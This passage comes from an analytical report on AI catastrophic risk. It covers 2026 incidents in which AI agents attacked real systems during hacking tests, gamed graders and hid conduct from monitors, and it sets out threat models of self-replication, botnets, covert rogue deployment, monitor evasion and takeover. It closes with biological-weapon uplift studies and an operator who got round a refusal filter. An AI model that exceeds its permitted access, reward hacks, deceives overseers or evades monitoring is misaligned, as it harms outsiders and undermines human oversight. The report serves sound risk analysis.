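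Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs that started from a particular point in the transcript. Three other models did so in 0 to 13% of runs.

A replay is still an experiment, and a model that is told a target is real has weaker evidence than one that finds out for itself. It might reasonably treat a summary from its testers as part of the test. But the result rules out the most reassuring explanation, that the agent would have stopped if someone had told it who the target was.

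### What other developers found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. In a later review, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

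All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside firm, Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the firm had left the connection open by mistake. The models then acted in quite different ways.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |
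| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated outsiders | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

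In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that judgement. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then ran the model again from that point. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without what came before it, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now says that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless. Even the research model may have stopped only by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

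Much less is public about the Meta case. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. According to CTV News, the model altered an unnamed company's internal systems, and Irregular said the incident stemmed from the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve an escape from the test environment. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that in August Meta was still planning its own account of what went wrong. The model's reasoning is not public, so the case adds little to either side.

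METR began collecting incidents before any of these disclosures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment, giving themselves extra permissions or making up results. This is evidence that the problem is not confined to one developer. How often such incidents occur is unknown, because nobody has published how many times the companies ran their agents. Anthropic's search alone suggests that the number is enormous.

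METR also keeps an updated list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). Of its cases, 25 combine overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But someone also has to act on the alarm, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. OpenAI's tools raised one in June, two weeks before the attack.

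### Misaligned models or careless tests

Cotra calls the attack on Hugging Face a major warning. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls it negligent testing of ordinary technology. Others say the agents were only pursuing a test score. All three descriptions could be accurate, but they lead to different expectations.

If negligence is the whole explanation, the incidents should stop once testers seal their networks, set solvable tasks and leave the usual safeguards on. It should also make little difference which model they test. There is a lot of evidence for the first expectation. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold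 in preliminary experiments. Anthropic's incidents would not have happened if Irregular had closed the connection. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, as one would expect of a misinformed but basically obedient system.

The second expectation fails. In Anthropic's replay of the GitHub attack, every model started from the same point in the same badly supervised test. One attacked in 83% of runs and the others in 13% at most. The poor supervision cannot explain that gap, because it was the same for all of them. AISI also points out that in some of its runs Mythos 5 had everything it needed to solve the task properly and targeted outsiders anyway. The agents in these tests are also hard to describe as "ordinary technology", because an ordinary server does not invent people to put pressure on a stranger when a technician leaves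 a network port open.

Careless testing gave the agents the opportunity, and something about the models determined whether they took it. Newport explains well why the incidents happened at these organisations in July 2026, but that explanation is a poor reason to expect the problem to go away unless testers and customers can be relied on never to give agents such an opportunity.

If the attack was a warning, similar conduct should appear in new settings after the old faults are gone, and it should get worse as models improve. The record is mixed. METR's 44 incidents come from agents that companies were using internally, and the faults range well beyond hacking. Mythos 5 reasoned in this self-serving way more often than Anthropic's less capable models. But in Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took seriously harmful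 actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That is an improvement if the simulation is a fair guide, but it may not be. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and nobody yet knows what they would do if they believed their surroundings were real.

All the attacks on outsiders that these organisations disclosed took place in hacking tests with safeguards removed. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic is probably right about the attacks, but less clearly right about the underlying habit of doing whatever completes the task and finding a reason afterwards.

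### Whether it matters that the agents wanted a score

During training, models sometimes learn to obtain the reward without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI uses the term for what happened in July. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had received rewards for this kind of behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which the website did not allow. The agent took full control of its own machine to change the time, and got the reward. Over one of the training runs, the model increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to access.

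People who say the agents were only trying to get a score usually mean this to be reassuring, because such an agent would have no reason to outlive its test or to harm anyone who is not in the way. Some of the evidence fits this view. The agents hid things from the grader more than from people, and the main coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it found no link to the programs in its own test. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents.

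Other evidence does not fit so well. Several agents ran experiments that would probably wreck their own task, in order to learn something about the grader for agents still working. Most of them thought they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would not have run the experiments. OpenAI attributes this behavior to having trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, a habit they then carried over to a channel it had never approved. That is plausible, and it means that the agents had picked up a second aim that nobody had intended them to have in this setting. Anthropic's finding about oversight also does not extend to AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 edited its own posts to avoid suspicion.

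"Reward hacking" is a form of misalignment, not an alternative to it. An agent that tries to trick a grader when its developer wants it to solve the problem is misaligned, even if its aim is petty. OpenAI itself calls the conduct misaligned, though it stresses that this took a rare combination of circumstances. This is enough for the first premise, and Hugging Face lost the same data regardless of what the agents intended.

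The motive matters more for predicting what agents will do next. If they attack outsiders because their tasks are impossible, developers can remove those tasks. OpenAI stopped training the research model while it worked on the causes. Better tasks would not help if the agents wanted power, and a lack of further incidents might only mean that they were hiding. The transcripts contain no evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

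But a narrow aim can lead to broad ones. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its malicious package, and it needed a phone number to get the email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use other people's credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. It needed the money only to finish an exercise. OpenAI's agents took over administrator accounts for similar reasons, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the message board. An agent with a task that lasts months instead of days would have more uses for money, accounts and computers, and more to lose if someone switched it off.

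## How a rogue deployment could become a catastrophe

The agents of summer 2026 hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The second premise of the argument requires an AI short of superintelligence to cause far greater harm, either millions of deaths or the breakdown of essential systems. Researchers have described three main routes to such harm. Copies of a model might escape and multiply, a swarm of agents might take over much of the internet, or hidden agents might gradually take control of the company that built them. Each route has several steps that must all succeed, and the evidence is much better for the early steps than for the late ones.

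### Escape and replication

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the replication route in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). In this scenario, a model makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spends it on computing power to run more copies of itself. The model need not be able to steal its own weights, because it may already have access to them. Five things must happen for this to end in catastrophe.

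1. The weights get out. Either the developer publishes them, or a thief or the model itself takes them.
2. The copies obtain computers good enough to run on, by paying for them or breaking into them.
3. They add new copies faster than they lose old ones.
4. They survive once companies and governments make a serious effort to shut them down.
5. They do enormous harm, which takes both the ability and some reason to do it.

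A rogue deployment first needs a copy of the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. Secret weights are harder to get. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI who wanted access to the weights in May 2026 needed a second person's approval. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) adds that the most capable models may need special hardware, and much more of it. The models that can escape most easily are therefore not the most dangerous ones, and a stolen frontier model would have trouble finding enough suitable hardware to run on.

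The technical skills needed for replication have improved quickly since 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that GPT-4 and Claude could manage parts of the process, such as setting up a basic server, but that even GPT-5 was far from managing all of it. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, while replication seemed to require tasks of several weeks. By June 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The copying step no longer looks like much of an obstacle either. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes experiments in which a system copied itself, including its weights. A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*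 reported agents that could break into computers to copy themselves.

AI models have done less well at earning money. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to make as much money as possible in four days, with $5,000 and internet access. It made nothing in any of four runs. In another experiment, an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale. Four days is a short time to start a business, though, and these models may be better at stealing money than earning it, since breaking into computers is among the things they do best. But if many copies of a model supported themselves by theft, a lot of people would have a reason to look for them.

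Whether such a population grows depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast they are shut down. Suppose that each month the copies obtain enough resources to increase their number by a fraction *g*, and that companies and police then find and switch off a fraction *s* of the total. The population changes by a factor of (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*) a month. If *g* is 0.5 and no copies are switched off, ten copies become about 1,300 in a year. If more than a third are switched off each month, the factor falls below 1 and the population shrinks, even if some copies are never found. These numbers are only an illustration, and there is little evidence about the real ones, but they show why routine early measures, such as cloud companies checking who their customers are, could matter more than an intensive response later.

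The last step has the least support. METR's 2023 paper argues that even "low-tech" threats could do significant harm if many copies carried them out on a massive scale. Fraud could do such harm, but even a large increase in online fraud would fall short of a catastrophe. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors have spent their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, suggests that new risks usually turn out to look much like old ones. On that view, a group of rogue copies would resemble a large criminal gang, which police forces have experience dealing with. To do more harm than a gang, the group would need a means of killing on a large scale, such as a biological weapon, and a reason to use it.

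*The AI Risk Spectrum* offers a partial explanation. Copies that hide better or earn more would replace the others, much as in natural selection, so the population could come to behave as if it wanted to survive even if the original model had no such aim. This requires the copies to differ in ways they pass on. Copies with identical weights would not evolve, but copies that retrained themselves or rewrote their own instructions might. Even then, selection would favour copies that are good at surviving, and mass murder seems an unlikely way for copies that live by fraud to survive. It would make more sense as a response to people trying to eliminate the copies, or as a by-product of something else.

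### A botnet across the internet

A botnet is a large set of computers that an intruder has secretly taken over and controls remotely. Criminals have run botnets for decades, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that AI agents could soon build a far more powerful one. He starts from the attack on Hugging Face and considers what a swarm of agents with the same misalignment but greater capabilities would have done. He worries that 6 to 12 months from September 2026, such a swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" and keeping control of it. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

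For this to happen, capabilities must keep rising fast. Amodei writes that they have done so since about the summer, because AI now helps to build its successors. A developer must again leave a large number of agents with a way out and fail to notice in time. The agents must still be inclined to use it, which is uncertain because Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in a simulation of its worst incident. The agents must also break into many different kinds of systems, from home routers to bank servers, faster than the owners can repair them. Amodei's phrase probably overstates what is feasible, because the machines on the internet are too varied for a single flaw to open them all, though a botnet that held a tenth of them would still be a disaster.

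The botnet would also have to keep working after the swarm was shut down. Most of its computers could not run a leading model, so the agents directing it would still be running in the developer's data centre, where the developer could switch them off. That would leave a lot of malicious software with no one to adapt it, which is a bad but familiar problem. The agents could avoid this by copying themselves to powerful machines elsewhere, but then they would face all the difficulties of replication.

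The damage Amodei estimates would not be a catastrophe as the second premise uses the term. Even $500 billion is less than a thousandth of the upper end of what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control. The botnet would cause a catastrophe only if it kept payments, hospitals or electricity from working in many countries for weeks. It might do so by accident, since agents using the computers for some trivial purpose would have no particular reason to keep the computers' other functions running.

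Attempts to stop the botnet might also do more harm than the botnet itself. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down networks could cause supply chains to collapse, and shutting down power could disable life-support equipment. An AI of modest ability could therefore cause a catastrophe if it were so hard to remove that a government shut down networks or power for everyone. This seems the most plausible way for a botnet to meet the second premise, though the harm from a shutdown would give governments a strong reason to try everything else first.

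### Control of the AI company from within

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is most worried about what agents might do while still inside the company that developed them. Cotra wrote in August 2026 that the attack seemed more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The remaining steps would take place inside the AI company.

1. Agents start a rogue deployment in the company's own data centre and keep it going. They need spare computers, the skill to stay hidden and an aim that lasts beyond a single task.
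2. They undermine the systems that are supposed to detect them. No person or independent system must find them in the meantime.
3. The company trains more capable models, which join them. The hidden agents must influence the training without anyone noticing, or the new models must side with them anyway.
4. The company hands over more and more of its research and operations, until the agents control it in practice. Its managers must go on trusting models that are working against them.
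5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same models, which use that position to seize power.

Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, and thought it plausible that events could then escalate to a takeover. The six-month estimate covers only that capability, not the takeover. Agents capable of the first step might not attempt it, and Cotra's fear depends on another jump in their ambition and willingness to deceive as large as the last one.

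METR's *Frontier Risk Report* provides good evidence about the beginning of this route. METR concluded that in early 2026 the internal agents of the four companies it studied plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

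"Minimal" here means very small, which at Anthropic was enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. The motive was also small. Models often have to finish a task within a limited budget of computing power, and have learned in training to finish it by almost any means, so they have a reason to take more. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

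David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a malicious Claude. He disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors can read most of a model's reasoning, and if they had been able to read Rein's notes, they would have caught him almost immediately. He estimated that a badly misaligned Claude would avoid being caught for a few days or at most weeks. METR also showed the best models at Anthropic 32 plans for getting around the monitoring, half of them good and half bad, and the models could barely tell the good ones from the bad.

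METR's finding that a rogue deployment would not survive an investigation is reassuring only if somebody is looking for the agents. OpenAI's experience in July showed that agents can organise for days while a company sees the warnings but does not understand them. The finding offers little comfort if the investigation begins a week late, although a week is too short for the later steps in Cotra's account.

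A more recent assessment covers only Anthropic. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on no private evidence except Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

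In the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that a model had severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If a model did, the company thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

For the models of July 2026, the best available judgement is that the second premise is probably false, at least with respect to misalignment. But developers are working hard to remove the main reason for that judgement. Better monitoring might or might not become the main protection before the models outgrow the current one. Someone who favours a halt can accept everything METR found and still argue that, because the risk is low at this level of capability, developers should stay there.

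Cotra's route to catastrophe depends on AI becoming more capable. If the company trained no better models after the second step, the hidden agents would keep their present abilities, and other people would still control their electricity. The third step gives the agents stronger allies, and the fourth and fifth become believable only when models are good enough for companies and armies to rely on them for nearly everything. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as expecting that the systems that emerge from AI-driven research will "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Systems that can do that easily are superintelligent by any ordinary standard, so the danger they pose belongs to the argument from superintelligence.

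Some evidence suggests that stronger models will arrive soon. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there, as measured by well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would fall. Mother Jones considers an overthrow by May 2027 an outlier prediction even among people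 who fear AI, most of whom give timelines of years.

Part of the path from a rogue deployment to a catastrophe does not require superintelligence. An essay by an Anthropic researcher, *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, focuses on AI systems far more capable than those that existed when it was written, but only about as capable as people. Like a human saboteur, such a system could do serious damage from inside an organisation that trusts it, for instance by planting flaws in software that power companies use. If it sabotages AI safety research instead, the harm comes later, from the model that the research was meant to make safe, which may be superintelligent.

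### Strength in numbers

The writer Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than we are, because there could be so many copies of it. A company that has just trained a human-level model could run an enormous number of copies on the same computers. If each copy could do roughly what a skilled person can, the company would have something like the workforce of a country. If the copies shared an aim that conflicts with ours, they could cooperate against us. They would not need bodies at first, because they could make money, pay or persuade people to act for them, and build up equipment in places that people cannot easily reach.

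The attack on Hugging Face makes it more believable than it was in 2022 that AIs would work together, because agents that were supposed to work separately joined forces. A population of AIs would not have to outnumber eight billion people to win, because hardly any of those people work on stopping AIs.

But running so many agents takes the developer's computers, so the argument describes a revolt inside AI companies, or one that begins after agents have captured whole data centres. It therefore depends on much of Cotra's route having already succeeded. A very large population of agents can also amount to a superintelligence, as with Amodei's country of geniuses. That leaves populations big enough to overwhelm their opponents but not to outthink them.

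Adding more copies also does little to overcome a weakness they all share. METR found that agents were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at ordinary engineering. A revolt depends on these skills, and copies with the same weakness may all approve the same bad plan, such as the San Francisco shopkeeper's order for a thousand toilet seat covers.

### What an AI would still need from people

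Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The study did not consider whether an AI would try to cause extinction. He summarises it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out.

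Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the radiation and the cold and dark that followed. Extinction through disease or climate change is harder to rule out. A germ that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But a combination of germs might kill nearly everyone who had not isolated themselves. An AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by having industry secretly produce huge quantities of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide.

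The team concluded that to succeed by any of these means, an AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without humans. Vermeer considers this immensely difficult but not impossible. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits.

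The study does not refute the second premise. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us", but either would be enough for the premise. A nuclear war that left survivors would be among the worst events in history, and an AI would not need to aim at extinction or be able to outlive us to cause one. It would still need access to the weapons. According to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, the full study treats two ways of getting that access as serious risks. An AI might deceive the people with authority to launch, or gain unauthorised control of the systems. How far an AI short of superintelligence could get with either is a separate question, and nuclear forces have had decades to prepare for human spies and hackers.

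RAND's fourth requirement applies more widely, because an AI that depends on people has to take their actions into account. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People run nearly all of these. They can cut off an escaped model's electricity, and if they stop replacing broken parts, it will eventually fail. An AI that understood this and wanted to keep running would try not to wreck the economy that supports it.

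This dependence protects us less in the short run. A system that can't repair its own chips can still do great harm in a week, and the agents of 2026 pursued narrow aims with no sign of considering whether the economy would survive another year. An AI may also be able to survive in one region with only a few of the five kinds of infrastructure. Even after containment, dormant copies could remain on scattered devices and restart when the networks come back, so Gruetzemacher wants responders to remove the threat before lifting the emergency measures.

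Gruetzemacher lists three worldwide emergency responses to a rogue AI, which Vermeer analysed for RAND. Governments could use other AI systems against it, shut down the internet, or set off electromagnetic pulses high above the Earth to disable electronics. Shutting down the internet would be ruinous, and the pulses would be worse. Because a rogue AI short of superintelligence would depend on infrastructure, people could probably defeat it, but they might do great damage in the process. In another RAND study, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building security systems on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get around. An attacker would then have to use methods with a substantial chance of failure, such as persuading people.

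Defence by other AI systems is the cheapest of Vermeer's three options and matters most for weaker AI. A rogue copy of an ordinary frontier model would face thousands of copies of similar models, whereas a superintelligence might face no equal. The defending models would have far more computing power and the cooperation of every company whose systems they were protecting. They could repair the flaws the rogue copy needs and search for it continuously. Better AI would therefore raise both of the rates above, *s* as well as *g*.

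The defenders may not be reliable. AI companies mostly monitor their models with their own models, because getting permission to use a competitor's is a hassle. 80,000 Hours compares this to asking a spy to catch a spy when both may be the same person. A company can test for collusion by planting made-up examples of misconduct and checking whether the monitor reports them, but as of May 2026 companies were not yet doing this on a large scale. Using models from several developers would also help, since they are less likely to share the same hidden faults. The risk of collusion or shared faults is a reason to doubt any particular defence, but it applies much less when many companies and governments defend themselves in different ways.

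### When humanity could not recover

A catastrophe becomes existential only if something prevents recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI could start a disaster does not establish that the disaster would spread, that efforts to stop it would fail, or that the survivors could never rebuild.

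By this standard, replication and the botnet could cause a catastrophe at most, because people would still control the power stations and the armies and would have time to learn from what went wrong. Sabotage by hidden agents could also be catastrophic without being permanent. Only the last stage of Cotra's route, in which AI systems control the development of their successors and then the armed forces, would directly remove people's ability to take back control. That stage is also the one that most clearly requires much more capable AI.

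The Existential Risk Observatory argues that this sets the bar too high, because conquerors seldom need to kill more than a small share of the people they conquer. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was about 0.01% of the population, equivalent to roughly a million people worldwide today. Once an AI is in control, it can take as long as it needs to cause human extinction, if that is its goal.

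This is a good reply to RAND, whose team asked how an AI could kill everyone, not how it could rule them. But the Dutch surrendered to an army as well as to the bombers. That army was already in the country and could occupy its towns and punish anyone who disobeyed. A swarm that holds half the internet to ransom has no such army, and would have to get one by hiring people, deceiving them or taking over their machines. The occupation of the Netherlands also ended after five years, because armies outside the country could still drive the Germans out. An AI's conquest could be permanent only if nobody remained outside its control.

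## Help with biological weapons and other misuse

The scenarios in which a rogue deployment leads to catastrophe are open to doubt because they all require the AI to have some reason to do enormous harm. With misuse, a person supplies the reason. Biological weapons are the main worry because a contagious disease keeps spreading after its release, so a single attacker could in principle kill millions. People disagree about how much AI would help such an attacker.

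### Why a little help could matter

Biological attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, who points out that most people do not want to commit terrorism. Would-be terrorists seldom have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Amodei fears that AI will give "malicious (but otherwise average) people" the intelligence to overcome this barrier. He thinks that if killing millions becomes easy, one of them will eventually do it. He adds that people who already have the expertise might carry out larger attacks with AI's help.

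In a simple model, the expected number of deaths a year is the number of people willing to attack, times the chance that each succeeds in a given year, times the deaths per successful attack. The figures in this table are made up, with a million deaths assumed per successful attack.

| Group | Willing people | Yearly chance of success without AI | Expected deaths a year without AI | AI multiplies the chance by | Extra expected deaths a year |
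|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 20,000 | 1.4 | 8,000 |
| Experts | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 5,000 |

Here the small improvement does more damage than the large one, because it applies to 2,000 times as many people. Together, the two groups would succeed about once every 40 years without AI and about once every 26 years with it.

The result depends heavily on novices' starting chance of success, which nobody knows. If it is 1 in 50 million, AI's help to novices adds only 80 expected deaths a year, and experts become the bigger worry. The essay *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that help to experts matters more and will come first. The model also treats the number of people willing to try as fixed, though an easier method might tempt more people.

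### From exam questions to the laboratory

People can already find a great deal of biological information with search engines, so the relevant measure is uplift, or how much AI raises a person's chance of success over what other tools allow. Anthropic points out that the internet is full of contradictory advice and that a website cannot help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. A good enough model could sort the advice and answer questions as they arise.

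In 2025 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions about laboratory problems to measure this sort of help. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models score 55 to 61%. METR notes that o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

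A person still has to get the knowledge out of the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several leading models and biology problems to solve on a computer. The novices beat a control group without AI on seven of eight sets of problems, and beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On SecureBio's test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score alone.

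*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether such help carries over to real laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site, which ran the trial, randomly divided 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

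Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Biology specialists and forecasters with strong records had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%.

This negative result is inconclusive, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the stage. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of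 success, to 2.62.

The trial gives no sign that these gains multiply across the many steps of an attack. If five independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing them all would rise more than fivefold (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4), but the same analysis puts the gain for the three central tasks together at only about 1.3. Laboratory work is also just one of an attacker's problems. The forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

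The newest evidence comes from a reanalysis of the same trial by SecureBio and RAND. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The first step was choosing materials, which takes only a computer and some knowledge. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly. Of these, 12 finished the task, which suggested that the rest lacked manual skill. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones, and the models had often given bad advice. Only 29 people began the manual stage with a plan that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at that stage was as high as 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original count.

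Models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though in the original trial 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the newer models' advice but did not have novices follow it in the lab. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about current ones, and it probably understates how much current models help.

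It also shows little about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that agents can now run some biological design software on their own, which lets people use it who previously could not and lets experts test far more designs. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used software of this kind to design complete genomes for viruses that kill bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked. These viruses do not infect people and may be useful in medicine, but they show that AI can also help experts make something new, beyond helping novices copy what already exists.

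### What developers and testers have seen

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their biological safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop a weapon. They did this as a precaution, and a company can fail to rule out a danger simply because its tests are poor. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), published by Anthropic, states that Anthropic's 2025 models clearly could not give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research, but that the company cannot give the same assurance about its current models.

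Some outside testers are more alarmed. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman describes a chatbot that gave him parts of a hypothetical attack he had not thought to ask about. The companies reply that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Relman and the companies could both be right, because an expert can see that an answer is dangerous without knowing whether a novice could act on it.

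Anthropic's September report describes five cases of scientists who used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme. Anthropic says no private company had published such evidence before. It does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of biologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not operate. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and set up the service to send any question Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator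 described the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

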